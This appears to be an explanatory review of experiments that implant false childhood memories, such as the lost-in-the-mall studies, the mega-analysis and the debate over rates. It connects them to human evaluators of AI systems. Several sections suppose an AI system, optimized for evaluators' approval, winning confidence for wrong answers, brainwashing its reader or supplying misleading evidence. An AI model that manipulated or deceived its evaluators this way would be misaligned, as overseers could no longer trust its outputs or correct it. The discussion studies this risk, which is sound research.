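# False memories and false beliefs planted by suggestion and doctored evidence, and what the rates mean for human evaluators

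## How the experiments work, and the question they raise about human evaluators

A false memory is a report of remembering an event, or a detail of an event, that did not occur. Psychologists have produced false memories in experiments since the 1970s, mostly by telling people something untrue about their past and then asking what they remember. Much of this research began with a concern in the early 1990s that psychotherapists using suggestive techniques might lead patients to remember childhood abuse that never happened. Expert witnesses still cite the findings in court.

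In some of the experiments, a student uses only one invented story and less than an hour of conversation, and some participants end up describing the invented event as something they lived through. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more common. If researchers can lead some people to remember invented events with such modest means, how much could a training process that selects words for their effect on evaluators influence what those evaluators believe?

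### Misleading details and invented events

In a misinformation experiment, participants witness an event and then receive misleading information about it. The misinformation effect is the resulting change in what they report about the event. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual three stages. Participants watch an event, such as a video of a burglary, then read an eyewitness account with false details, for example that the burglar stole jewellery when he stole money, and finally take a memory test. *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?* (Nichols and Loftus, 2019) gives an example in which participants saw slides of a burglar picking up a hammer, later read a text in which he had a screwdriver, and then had to choose between the two tools. The misleading information can also come from a fellow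 witness. Researchers have shown two people slightly different pictures of a desk, one with a pen on it and one without, let them believe they saw the same picture, and had them recall it together.

In an implantation study, researchers suggest to participants that an invented event happened to them, usually in childhood, and measure how many come to report it. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published the first well-known one in 1995, with 24 participants and a story about getting lost in a shopping mall. Psychologists still call the method "lost in the mall". Later researchers have suggested to participants that they rode in a hot-air balloon, got in trouble with a teacher, or spilled a punch bowl over the parents of a bride.

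Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, separate implantation from two milder procedures. In imagination inflation, participants repeatedly imagine an event that did not happen. In false feedback, they receive mostly generic information suggesting that they probably experienced the event. In implantation, they receive more apparent proof, such as a story that seems to come from a parent or a picture of them at the scene. Both examples are doctored evidence, meaning a photograph, video, record or testimony fabricated or altered to support a false claim.

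### An implantation study from start to finish

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (*Lost in the mall again*, 2023) repeated the 1995 study at two Irish universities and published their procedure in unusual detail, which makes their study a convenient example.

Each participant came with a parent or other older relative, and the researchers questioned the relative first. They asked for true stories from the participant's childhood about events that each happened within a single day, like a car journey or a trip to the beach. They ruled out traumatic events and family folklore, meaning stories the family told over and over. They also asked where the family used to shop when the participant was about five, who went along, and which shops would have caught the child's eye. The design depended on the next question, which was whether the participant had ever got lost in a shopping centre or department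 store. If the relative said yes, or said no without much confidence, the researchers dropped the participant. They lost 63 people at this stage and kept 123.

The researchers used the shopping details to write the invented story. In one participant's version, a five-year-old ran ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville, lost sight of their mother, cried, and got back to her with the help of an elderly lady.

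The participant then received an online booklet of four stories, the third always invented and the others true. The instructions stated that the stories came from the relative and that the study was meant to find out why people remember some childhood events and not others. Under each story the participant wrote whatever they could remember, or "I don't remember this".

The first interview took place one to two weeks later, in a video call of 20 to 30 minutes with a researcher who knew neither the participant nor the family. The interviewer went through the stories in the same order, asked open questions, and pressed for detail until the participant seemed to have nothing to add. If participants got stuck, the interviewer used stock prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". Participants rated the clarity of each memory from 1 to 10, and also rated their confidence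 that they would remember more with time. A second interview followed after another week or two, in the same format.

At the end of that second interview, the researchers asked participants whether they remembered each event. If a participant said no, the researchers asked whether they believed it had happened. They didn't ask this of participants who said yes, because they feared it would make them suspicious. They also asked how willing the participant would be to testify to the event in court. The interviewer then revealed that one of the stories was made up, asked the participant to pick it out, and explained the purpose of the study. Participants could withdraw their data at this point, and the researchers surveyed participants a week later to check whether any false memory or belief remained after the debriefing.

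Two researchers who had not conducted the interview then read what the participant had said about each event and coded it as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory. One of the two senior investigators settled any disagreement. The coding required judgment. One participant, responding to a true story about a family trip to Belfast, claimed to remember "bits and pieces" and then mentioned the aunt, the hotel lobby and the open-top bus. One coder called this a full memory, another called it partial, and the third decided it was full.

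Other researchers vary the procedure, and some hold three interviews. In a study by Porter and colleagues, reviewed in *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), the interviewers taught guided imagery to participants who could not recall the invented event and encouraged them to think about it every night. Wade and colleagues replaced the written story with a doctored photograph, pasting real childhood pictures of the participants into a photograph of a balloon ride. Shaw and Porter told some participants that they had committed a crime in early adolescence, and used methods from interrogations that produce false confessions, including long pauses, social pressure and supposedly incontrovertible evidence.

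### What counts as a false memory

A false belief is accepting that a suggested event happened, with or without any experience of remembering it. A false memory also requires the person to report remembering the event. A participant can therefore leave such a study convinced that the event happened and still remember nothing of it. Believing without remembering is ordinary, and Otgaar and colleagues give the example of one's own birth. People can also vividly recollect an event that they no longer believe took place.

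Researchers differ on how much a participant must remember to count as having a false memory, and most distinguish partial memories from full ones. Murphy and colleagues required at least one remembered element, however minor, for a partial memory. A participant who only reasoned "I suppose my mam would have been upset if I was lost" had no memory. Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, recoded the transcripts of eight studies using a single scheme. For a partial false memory, a participant had to accept the event at least moderately, describe some mental image of it, and add something that was not in the suggestion. A full one required a moderate amount of all three. Brewin and Andrews would reserve the word "full" for a recollective experience that the person also trusts as a true record. This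 is stricter, since many participants are unsure how to interpret the images in their heads.

Studies can report two rates. The coder-judged rate is the share of participants whom trained readers of the interview transcripts classify as having a false memory. The self-reported rate is the share who say they remember the suggested event. Coders have only the participant's words to go on, and people use "remember" loosely or go along with what the interviewer seems to want. Scoboria and colleagues compare "I remember" with "I confess", which does not establish that the speaker believes he is guilty. A participant's own yes or no doesn't depend on a coder's judgment, but it doesn't show how rich the memory is or how the person understood the question.

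Scoboria and colleagues found rates from 0% to 65% across published implantation studies of healthy young adults. The 0% rate came from an experiment in which a sibling, not a trained interviewer, suggested that the participant had once had an enema, which few people find plausible. Differences in the event, the interviewer and the definition of a memory probably all contribute to the spread. Researchers still dispute whether the transcripts of the Irish study show a rate of about a third or perhaps as low as 4%.

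### How a suggestion turns into a memory

The most common explanation for the results of both kinds of experiment is an error in source monitoring, the process by which people attribute a thought or image to its origin, such as experience, imagination or hearsay. People have to infer the origin of a memory from what the memory is like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a news story remembered as sound without pictures, which a person will probably attribute to radio rather than television. On average, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. The inference goes wrong when something suggested or imagined has the features of a real memory.

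In the burglary experiment, the participant remembers a screwdriver, forgets that it came from the text, and believes it was in the slides. The participant does more in an implantation study. At the interviewer's urging, they try to picture the shop, the crying and the elderly lady, and a week later the picture comes to mind again, perhaps mixed with the memory of a real shop. Scoboria and colleagues add that the relative's supposed testimony may lead people to lower their standards for accepting such a picture as a memory.

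According to Hyman and Kleinknecht, as summarized by Drouin and colleagues, a false memory forms under three conditions. The person must accept the event as plausible, construct a memory of it as a story or an image, and then mistake that construction for personal experience. Mazzoni, Loftus and Kirsch (2001), in *Changing beliefs about implausible autobiographical events*, added belief as a step between plausibility and memory, because a person can think an event could happen to someone without believing it happened to them. They also studied plausibility and belief separately from memory. Participants who had no recollection of certain events read accounts of them, and in one experiment also received a personalized suggestion, to see whether the events would come to seem more plausible and more likely to have happened to the participants.

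The resulting sequence is plausibility, belief, imagery, and misattribution, and people drop out of it at different points. A participant who objects that it must have been a brother who got lost has stopped at the beginning, and one who takes the relative's word for it but pictures nothing has stopped at belief. The order is not strict, because some participants picture the event vividly and then deny remembering it.

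### The person who judges an AI system's answers

A human evaluator is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output developers use to train, select or approve it. Examples include someone who marks the better of two draft answers and an engineer who reads an AI system's report on a piece of software before approving a change to it. Developers depend heavily on such people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, an article on training AI systems to act on human values, describes data from humans about those values as the most important data of all.

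An optimizer here means any process that selects outputs for the response they get, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Training on human ratings is one example. If a confident wrong answer earns better ratings than a hesitant right one, training will make confident wrong answers more frequent. The Irish researchers wrote one story for each participant and could not try a thousand versions and keep the most effective. Some people therefore read the experimental rates as a lower bound on what an optimizer could do. Others think a childhood-memory interview is too unlike an evaluator's work for the rates to be much of a guide.

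Some proposals for supervising AI would put people in the evaluator's position many times over. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a hypothetical man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best way he then knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment. It is an idealization that nobody can build as described.

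Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a town should replace an old footbridge. He delegates the question of what a repair would cost. The reply is that a repair would cost nearly as much as a new bridge, because the foundations need work in either case. Hugh has not seen the foundations. He can use the reply in his own answer, ask further questions about it, or reject it. If it is wrong and he finds it convincing, he will pass the error on to whoever asked him.

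In plain HCH, a copy of Hugh wrote that reply. Christiano also defined a variant, max-HCH, in which a learning algorithm produces whatever output a human who has consulted max-HCH would rate highest. There, the sentence about the foundations comes from an algorithm that optimizes for Hugh's approval. Plain HCH has a related difficulty. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano whether HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person who reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano replied that when the chain of questions never ends, the definition allows many solutions, and ruling out a bad one would take work.

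Hugh can make this mistake without remembering anything about the footbridge. He only has to misjudge one sentence, which he may have forgotten by evening. In the sequence above, an evaluator's mistake can be complete at the stage of belief, with no imagery or misattribution. Psychologists still debate how far persuasion and memory distortion overlap, and the subtitle of *On the persuadability of memory* is the question of whether changing people's memories is "no more than changing their minds". Memory does come into an evaluator's work in one common situation, when the evaluator reads a long document, then reads an AI system's summary of it and approves the summary without checking it against the document. That evaluator is in much the same position as the participant who saw a hammer in the slides and then read about a screwdriver.

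## The view that many people can be led to remember events that never happened

Several psychologists who run implantation studies, including Elizabeth Loftus, Kimberley Wade, Alan Scoboria, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, think that ordinary people come to remember invented events fairly often and that it doesn't take much to make this happen. They estimate that it happens to about a third of participants in a typical study, and some of them expect that more time and pressure would raise that share. They care less about the exact figure than about the fact that it happens at all.

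### The early experiments

Loftus's group first tried the idea on Chris, a 14-year-old boy. His older brother Jim helped them write a paragraph in which Chris, aged five, got lost in a shopping mall in Spokane, Washington, cried heavily, and found his family with the help of an elderly man. Chris wrote about this event and three real ones daily for five days. Over those days he remembered that the man was "really cool" and that his mother had scolded him. A few weeks later he could describe the man's blue flannel shirt and glasses, and he rated the memory's clarity 8 out of 11, higher than he rated two of the three real ones. When the researchers told him that one of the four events was false and asked him to guess which, he picked a real one.

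*The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes Chris's case and then the study of 24 adults that made the method famous. The Irish researchers later copied the study's procedure. Seven of the 24 (29%) wrote in the booklet that they remembered getting lost, fully or in part. One of them decided at the first interview that she didn't remember it, and the other six (25%) kept to their accounts through the second. The participants also remembered something about 49 of their 72 real events (68%).

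The false memories were less detailed than the real ones. The seven people who reported one in the booklet described it in about 50 words, against 138 for a real event. When the researchers revealed the deception, 19 of the 24 participants correctly picked the mall story as the invented one. Loftus and Pickrell argue that this doesn't mean hardly anyone had believed the story, because some people identified it by elimination. One woman went through the other three stories, decided that each had happened, and concluded that the mall must be the fake. She then added, "I totally remember walking around in those dressing rooms." Another woman, whom the researchers misled in the same way for a television news programme, found the truth so hard to accept that she telephoned both of her divorced parents to check.

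With 24 participants, each person counts for about four percentage points, so the 25% is a loose estimate. Getting lost is also common, so a participant might build the memory out of a real occasion that the relative has forgotten. In the first experiment of *False memories of childhood experiences*, Hyman, Husband and Billings (1995) suggested other events to 20 students, either a night in hospital with a high fever or a birthday party with a clown. Nobody recalled the event at the first interview. At the second, four students (20%) did, and one of them described the hospital staff and a visit from a church friend.

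The second experiment used stranger events and 51 students. In one story the child knocked a punch bowl over the parents of a bride. In another the sprinklers went off in a grocery store, and in the third the child, left alone in a parked car, released the brake and the car rolled into something. Again nobody recalled the event at first, but 18% did at the second interview and 25% at the third. One student first said, "I have no clue. I have never heard that one before." At the next interview the same student described an outdoor wedding, children running around, a big mess, and a telling-off. Students who talked early on about related things they knew were more likely to falsely recall the event. Loftus and Pickrell suggest this happens because a person who knows what weddings are like can store the invented detail alongside that knowledge and later retrieve the two together.

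Porter and colleagues (1999) tried to plant memories of frightening events, such as a serious animal attack or an accident. Drouin and colleagues report that 26% of the 77 students produced a complete false memory and another 30% a partial one. The total of 56% is more than double the figure from the mall study, but Porter's interviewers also used more intensive methods, with guided imagery and nightly homework. The students rated these memories as less vivid than their real ones and had less confidence in them.

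Parents forget things, so a few of these events could conceivably have happened. *Creating False Memories* (Loftus, 1997) cites an experiment by Nicholas Spanos and collaborators that avoids this problem, because it concerned the day after the participant's birth, which almost certainly no adult can remember. They persuaded participants that they had probably been born in a hospital that hung coloured mobiles over the cribs. They then hypnotized half of the participants and guided them back in imagination to the crib, and led the other half through a similar exercise without hypnosis. Afterwards, 46% of the hypnotized group and 56% of the others reported remembering the mobile. Among everyone who reported a memory of infancy, 49% thought it was real and 16% called it a fantasy.

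### How the reports grow with each interview

The table gives the share of participants whom researchers judged to remember the invented event, fully or in part, at each stage of four experiments. The last row is the Irish replication of the mall study.

| Invented event | Participants | Booklet | Interview 1 | Interview 2 | Interview 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in a mall (United States) | 24 | 29% | 25% | 25% | none held |
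| Hospital stay or birthday clown | 20 | none used | 0% | 20% | none held |
| Punch bowl, sprinklers or runaway car | 51 | none used | 0% | 18% | 25% |
| Lost in a shopping centre (Ireland) | 123 | 15% | 19% | 35% | none held |

The original mall study is the only one in which the number of false memories did not grow over repeated interviews. In Porter's experiment, 35% of the people who formed a false memory did so at the first interview, 50% at the second and 15% at the third.

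Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, say that participants often begin by merely entertaining the suggestion and end with a rich recollection, and that their own ratings of the memory rise along with the judges'. Imagination is probably the cause, since an implantation interview consists partly of asking people to imagine the event again. Loftus describes an experiment in which people rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them as children. Two weeks later, some of them imagined one of these events, such as tripping and breaking a window with a hand. When they rated the list again, 24% of those who had imagined the window had become more confident that it happened, against 12% of those who had not. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger found that the more often people imagined doing a trivial action,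 such as breaking a toothpick, the more likely they were to remember having done it.

Nash and colleagues go further and reject the idea that laboratory rates mark an upper limit. In the laboratory, a graduate student in their twenties meets a volunteer a few times over a week or two, while a therapist who believes in buried trauma has a vulnerable client, a good deal of authority, and many weeks. Nash and colleagues call the laboratory procedure a "weak analog" of such therapy and predict that more sessions would produce more and stronger false memories.

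Some therapy clients have formed far more extreme false memories than any student in these experiments. After treatment by a psychiatrist who used hypnosis, Nadean Cool, a nurse's aide in Wisconsin, believed that she had belonged to a satanic cult and had watched the murder of a childhood friend. She later decided that the memories were false, sued, and settled for $2.4 million in 1997. But nobody knows how many clients had similar treatment and formed no such memories, so cases like hers can't be used to calculate a rate.

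The interview figures also only partly support the prediction. The rate in Hyman's second experiment rose by 18 points between the first two interviews and then by about 8, and Porter also found fewer new cases at the third interview. A rate that rises over three interviews might level off by the fifth, and none of these researchers held a fifth. Participants also recalled more real events over time, from 89% to 95% in Hyman's second experiment and from 75% to 87% in the Irish one. Perhaps repeated effort brings back real memories and builds false ones by much the same process, as source monitoring would predict. Or perhaps people who keep hearing the same question become readier to call a vague image a memory. Rising totals alone can't separate these explanations, and much depends on what researchers accept as a memory.

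### One scheme for 423 transcripts

Researchers have counted very different things as a false memory. Heaps and Nash asked participants to rate how much of the event they remembered, and accepted "a little" as enough. Pezdek and colleagues required specific details that the suggestion had not contained. Loftus and Pickrell did not define a full memory. Scoboria and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to average rates based on such different criteria, which ruled out an ordinary meta-analysis. They instead did what they call a mega-analysis, in which they went back to the data on each participant and rescored everyone in the same way.

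They asked researchers in four countries for transcripts of the final interviews from published studies of adults, and obtained them for eight studies with 423 participants, most of them undergraduates. Four of the studies had used the hot-air balloon ride and two had used trouble with a teacher. Raters scored seven things in each transcript:

- whether the participant said they remembered the event
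- how far they accepted the suggested details
- how much they added
- how much they pictured
- how coherent the story was
- how much emotion it contained
- whether they denied, at the end, having any memory of it

A different pair of raters scored each feature, so raters impressed by someone's vivid imagery could not let that affect the acceptance score. The two raters in a pair agreed 72% to 100% of the time, depending on the item.

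Scoboria and colleagues defined a false memory by acceptance, elaboration and imagery. On the acceptance scale, 1 meant that the participant accepted parts of the suggestion and rejected others, 2 was moderate and meant that they accepted it without actively rejecting anything, and 3 meant that they accepted it completely. Moderate imagery meant two to four images. To choose the cutoffs, the researchers looked at how the other ratings changed as they made the criteria stricter. The raters' overall impression that a participant had a memory, scored from 0 to 3, averaged 0.4 among people who only accepted the event, 1.2 in the partial group, 1.9 in the full group and 2.4 in the robust group.

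| Category | What the raters found | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | Complete acceptance, with at least moderate elaboration and imagery | 47 | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, with at least moderate elaboration and imagery | 46 | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | At least moderate acceptance, with some elaboration and imagery but less than the full category requires | 36 | 8.5% |
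| Accepted | Some acceptance, but too little else to count as a memory | 97 | 23.0% |
| Rejected | A strong mental picture, but a denial of remembering at the end | 44 | 10.4% |
| No memory | No sign of acceptance or of a memory | 153 | 36.2% |

The top three rows add up to about 30%, which is the main source of the claim that roughly a third of people form false memories. Including people who accepted the event without remembering it raises the share to 53%.

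Of the 30%, the evidence is considerably better for the 22% with full or robust memories than for the 8.5% with partial ones. Scoboria and colleagues left the words "I remember" out of their definition, so they could use those words as a check. Of the 93 people in the full and robust groups, 85 had clearly said that they remembered the event, compared with only 13 of the 36 in the partial group. Counting only the people who met the criteria and also said they remembered gives 98 people, or 23%. Many participants had also rated how far they remembered the event, as opposed to simply knowing about it. People with full or robust memories scored about 1.3 standard deviations above those with no memory, which is a large gap. People with partial memories, pooled with those who only accepted the event, scored about 0.4 above.

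The 44 people in the rejected group added details that fitted the suggested event about as closely as those from people with full memories, and only their denial at the end set them apart. An interviewer who never asked the question that prompted this denial, or a reader who saw only the earlier part of the transcript, could easily have mistaken them for people who remembered.

Scoboria and colleagues included every participant from the eight studies, even those in control conditions that the original researchers had expected to produce few false memories or to prevent them, which probably lowered the overall rate. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, probably raised it, as they acknowledge. They also had to leave out four studies whose transcripts no longer existed, including the mall study, Hyman's and Porter's. Those four studies covered 221 people and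 had reported an average rate of 39.5%, each using its own definition of a false memory.

### Which suggestions worked best

Because the studies had used different techniques, Scoboria and colleagues could compare rates with and without each one.

Some researchers put personal details into the story, such as the name of the participant's actual teacher. In one study, the story was that the participant and a named best friend had put slime in that teacher's desk. The false memory rate was 39.6% with such details and 24.0% without them. It was 37.3% with instructions to imagine the event and 19.0% without them. The rate was somewhat higher for stories without a doctored photograph than for those with one.

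Three studies, with 89 participants in total, had conditions that combined personal details, imagination, and a story without a photograph. Among those participants, the false memory rate was 46.1%, against 26.3% for everyone else, and about 70% accepted the event to some degree. Scoboria and colleagues suggest that familiar details may make the story more credible and give the person something to search memory with, and that the thoughts and images that come to mind may then be embellished with each round of imagining. A few sentences also leave the person freer to fill in the scene than a photograph, which shows exactly what it looked like.

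This account is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it because participants were not randomly assigned to techniques across the eight studies. Scoboria and colleagues also warn that the studies differed in other ways. For example, the photographs always showed a balloon ride, so a lower rate with photographs could partly reflect how hard it is to believe that one has forgotten such an event. The 46.1% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 56%. It is better read as evidence that the rate can go well above the average than as the rate a particular method will produce.

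### The Irish replication

The mega-analysis recoded old studies, while Murphy and colleagues collected new data. They preregistered their study, publishing the planned method and analysis in advance, because critics had complained for years about the 1995 study's 24 participants, its undefined categories, and its reliance on the researchers' own judgment of who remembered what. They said beforehand that they would count any rate between 15% and 35% as a successful replication.

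The coder-judged rate was 35%, the top of that range. Of the 123 participants, 10 (8%) had a full false memory by the second interview and 33 (27%) had a partial one. Three people said throughout that they remembered getting lost, even after the researchers told them the story was invented, so they may have been recalling something real. Leaving them out lowers the rate only to 33%.

The coding was less reliable. Two coders independently sorted the accounts into full, partial and no memory, and their agreement was 0.60 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, which include partial and no memory, so the coders may have disagreed about whether some accounts showed any memory at all. This matters because about three quarters of the false memories were partial.

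When the researchers asked the participants just before the debriefing, 14% said that they remembered the event, and another 52% said that they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. Two thirds of the sample therefore remembered or believed in an event that the researchers had made up. The coders' figure for remembering the invented event was two and a half times the participants'. The gap was much smaller for real events, of which coders counted 87% as remembered and participants counted 75%.

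Those self-reports were not very stable either. Of the 18 people who had described some memory of the event in the booklet, 10 said at the end that they didn't remember it. Of the 105 who had described none, 9 now said they did. So about half of the final self-reported memories came from people who had already described some memory after reading one paragraph, and the interviews added the rest.

On average the false memories were also weaker than the real ones. People whom the coders judged to have a false memory rated their willingness to testify to it at 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 10, against 6.7 for their real memories. Among people who themselves said they remembered the event, the figure was 5.3. As in 1995, most participants (85%) picked out the invented story once they knew there was one. Murphy and colleagues offer the same explanation as Loftus and Pickrell, and add that families often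 told many of the real stories, which would have made it easy to find the invented one by elimination.

### What outsiders made of the accounts

A false memory can do harm through the people who hear it as well as the person who has it. To study this, Murphy and colleagues showed passages about the invented event from 111 of the second interviews to 1,006 members of the Irish public, who acted as mock jurors. Each juror read one extract about a real event and one about the invented event, from different people, without being warned that any of the stories might be false.

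In one extract, the participant says they remembered nothing last time, then describes running down a flight of stairs into Penneys, a clothing shop, and meeting an old woman with grey hair. Asked what she looked like, the participant adds that she wore a navy skirt and remarks that it's weird to remember that.

The jurors thought the speaker was describing a real recollection in 39% of cases. The coders thought so in 32% of the same extracts, but only 12% of the speakers had said they remembered the event. When a speaker had claimed a memory, 70% of jurors believed the event had happened. Murphy and colleagues conclude that implanted memories can look convincing to outsiders and may lead them to believe the event happened.

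The jurors' other answers make that conclusion less striking. Even when the speaker said they neither remembered the event nor believed it had happened, 58% of jurors thought it had. A claimed memory raised that share by only about 12 percentage points. The jurors may have taken their cue from the interviewer, whose opening question treated the event as a fact, and they had no particular reason to be suspicious.

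The jurors may be the more instructive group for thinking about human evaluators. They didn't have to remember anything, only read a short text about something they couldn't check and decide whether it was true. A majority accepted a false claim that the text took for granted. An evaluator who knows that an AI system makes mistakes would presumably be warier, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

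### Why the proponents care less about the exact rate

Loftus and Pickrell called their study an "existence proof" that a person can come to remember a whole event that never happened. They did not claim that a quarter of people, or any other percentage, are susceptible. Later proponents defend a rate, and object when critics propose a much lower one, but they mostly hold that nobody should expect a single figure. Scoboria and colleagues write that false memories are very rare under some conditions and very common under others. Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, stress that the rate also depends heavily on how researchers code the accounts.

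Brewin and Andrews put the rate of full false memories at 15% or less. Nash and colleagues, in their reply, think this is too low, but they argue that even a 15% rate would matter. They compare it to a drug that harmed 15% of the people who took it, which regulators would quickly withdraw, and to post-traumatic stress disorder, which people don't dismiss as rare though it affects an estimated 6.8% of American adults at some point in their lives.

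A defence lawyer who wants to cast doubt on one witness only needs to show that false memories can arise, so a modest rate is enough. But estimating how many evaluators in a hundred would accept a false claim requires the rate itself, measured under conditions like the evaluators' own.

Wade, Loftus and their co-authors restated this view in *Still Lost in the Mall*, after a reanalysis of the Irish transcripts put the rate as low as 4%. They argue that people reconstruct all memories from pieces of real experience, so they expect false memories to contain some true details and don't accept that such details make a memory true. They also argue that even a low rate can matter in practice, and that the important finding is that suggestion can plant a memory of an event that never happened.

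## The view that full false memories are rare and the reported rates too high

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews, two British psychologists who study memory and trauma, think their colleagues have made false memories of childhood look much more common than they are. They accept that some people in these experiments clearly become convinced of an event that never happened. But they argue that most of the people counted in published studies as having false memories either didn't trust what came to mind or were remembering something real. Both have worked as expert witnesses, for the prosecution and for the defence, and they worry most about the courts. Harvey Weinstein's lawyers, for example, cited the mall study to cast doubt on his accusers, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), a statement from Andrews's university.

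### The 2016 review and its figure of 15%

Brewin and Andrews reviewed 61 studies covering all three methods: imagination inflation, false feedback and implantation. One of their main concerns was how loosely people talk about memory. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked participants about nonexistent film footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Two thirds appeared to say they remembered it, but closer questioning showed that 80% of these answers expressed a belief that the footage existed, without any experience of remembering it.

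The two milder methods, imagination and false feedback, had small effects. Imagining an event usually made people think it more likely to have happened, but in 13 of the 14 data sets with the relevant figures, it raised ratings by a point or less on a seven- or eight-point scale, compared with not imagining it. False feedback moved ratings further, by more than two points in 8 of 19 data sets. The average answer still almost always stayed on the "did not happen" side of the scale. Brewin and Andrews therefore describe the typical participant as less sure that the event didn't happen, rather than as believing that it did. Nash and colleagues replied that this is unsurprising, since researchers who run imagination studies mostly aim to change people's confidence and don't expect to create memories.

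Brewin and Andrews sorted the implantation rates reported in 22 data sets by how strictly each study defined a memory. The averages in the table give more weight to larger studies.

| What the researchers counted | Sets of data | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recollective experience, including vague images and speculation | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| Recollective experiences, leaving out images that participants did not take for memories | 11 | 25% | 16% |
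| Clear memories, with some evidence that the participant trusted them | 8 | 15% | 12–15% |

The rows of this table cover different studies, and no study appears in both the second and the third, so the fall from 47% to 15% doesn't track one group of people under stricter and stricter definitions. The 15% comes from eight sets of data with 463 participants, three of them from Ira Hyman's group. In those same eight, about 33% of participants had some recollective experience, so the stricter definition roughly halved the rate. The 47% also looks like a mistake. Weighting the rates in Brewin and Andrews's table by the number of participants reproduces their 25% and 15%, but gives about 40% for the first row. This doesn't affect the 15%, which is the figure that people argue about.

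Brewin and Andrews suspect that even 15% is too high, partly because participants doubted their memories. In one punch-bowl study, students whose memories the researchers classed as clear rated their confidence in them at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the middle. In an experiment that suggested a false balloon ride to 89 students, the researchers judged that 36% had a memory of the ride, but only 20% of the students said they did.

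Guided imagery is another reason for caution about the reported rates. In studies that instructed participants to picture the event, researchers found false memories, as each study defined them, in 46% of participants, compared with 27% in studies without that instruction. Participants' own ratings of belief and memory were about equally low in both. If an interviewer asks someone to describe what the wedding might have looked like, a coder who later reads the description may well mistake imagination for recollection.

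Some of the memories may also have been true. In the punch-bowl study, the researchers suggested to students that they had knocked a punch bowl over the bride's parents at a wedding. The one example they printed of a clear false memory came from a student who remembered bumping a table so that some glasses tipped over, and who added, "I don't think there was an actual pitcher or anything". Perhaps the student had changed the suggested story, or had once bumped into a table. Researchers rely on parents to rule out real events, but parents don't hear about everything that happens outside the home.

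### Whether 15% is an upper bound

The most disputed claim in Brewin and Andrews's review is that "the upper bound would seem to be about 15% of participants". Nash and colleagues rejected the idea of any upper bound. They argued that laboratory suggestion is weak compared with months of therapy. They also pointed out that some of the studies included conditions that researchers had designed to produce few false memories. An average that includes such conditions can't show how many people are susceptible when someone is trying hard to plant a memory.

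The 15% is based on eight rates that run from 3% to 26%, and an average is not a maximum. In *False Memories and Free Speech*, Andrews and Brewin (2016) accepted that a couple of studies had found 25% or 26%. They explained that the 15% allows for three things that probably inflate the published rates: journals publish few failures, coders identify more memories than participants do, and some of the supposedly false events may have happened. They called the final figure a matter of judgement. The 15% is a reasonable rough average for full false memories in the laboratory, but there is little support for treating it as a limit on what suggestion can do.

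Andrews and Brewin had a better answer to two other commentators, who had objected that coders can also miss memories that participants really have. To check, they went back to the balloon experiment with 89 students. In 41% of the cases where observers had credited a participant with a memory, the participant did not report one. When observers had found no memory, only 9% of participants disagreed. Both errors occur, but correcting both would lower the rate.

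Andrews and Brewin also saw support in the mega-analysis of 423 transcripts, because their 15% lies between its 11% for robust memories alone and its 22% for robust and full memories together. The results do agree, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the eight studies in the mega-analysis had also contributed to the 15%.

They also replied to the claim that laboratory suggestion is weak. A therapist can suggest abuse many times but can't claim to have been there, as the parent seems to do in an implantation study. Andrews and Brewin suspect that this deception, combined with pressure to remember, produces most of the false memories in the laboratory, because milder methods without such apparent proof produce far fewer. They say nobody can yet tell whether therapy or the laboratory produces more false memories.

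If the critics are right about the deception, the rates apply mainly to situations where someone can supply convincing but false proof from a trusted source. A human evaluator may sometimes be in that situation, because an AI system's output can include quotations, records and references. How much the evaluator trusts that material would then matter more than the number of interviews.

The exchange was bad-tempered, and the complaints about peer review have no bearing on the rate of false memories. Nash and colleagues noted that the journal had accepted the review in 28 days, when its other research articles that year took 282 days on average, and said that it probably hadn't been peer reviewed. Andrews and Brewin answered that referees at other journals had been openly hostile to an almost identical version, with one calling it "a biased rant dressed up in pseudoscientific clothes".

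### How coding turned 30% into 70%

The study by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) is the clearest case of a reported rate depending on how a false memory is defined. The 60 students in it discussed one true event and one false one in three interviews about a week apart. Half were told that between the ages of 11 and 14 they had committed an assault, an assault with a weapon or a theft that brought them into contact with the police. The other half were told of an emotional event that involved no crime, such as a dog attack. Shaw and Porter reported that 21 of the 30 students in the crime group, or 70%, developed rich false memories of the crime.

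Their definition sounds strict. A participant had to:

- describe the event in the last interview
- include the suggested location and the friend who was supposedly there
- add at least ten details that the interviewer had not supplied
- have failed to recall the event when the interviewer first mentioned it
- say that they had not talked to their parents about the study
- say "yes", after the researchers revealed the deception, when asked whether they had believed that they had forgotten the event and that it had really happened

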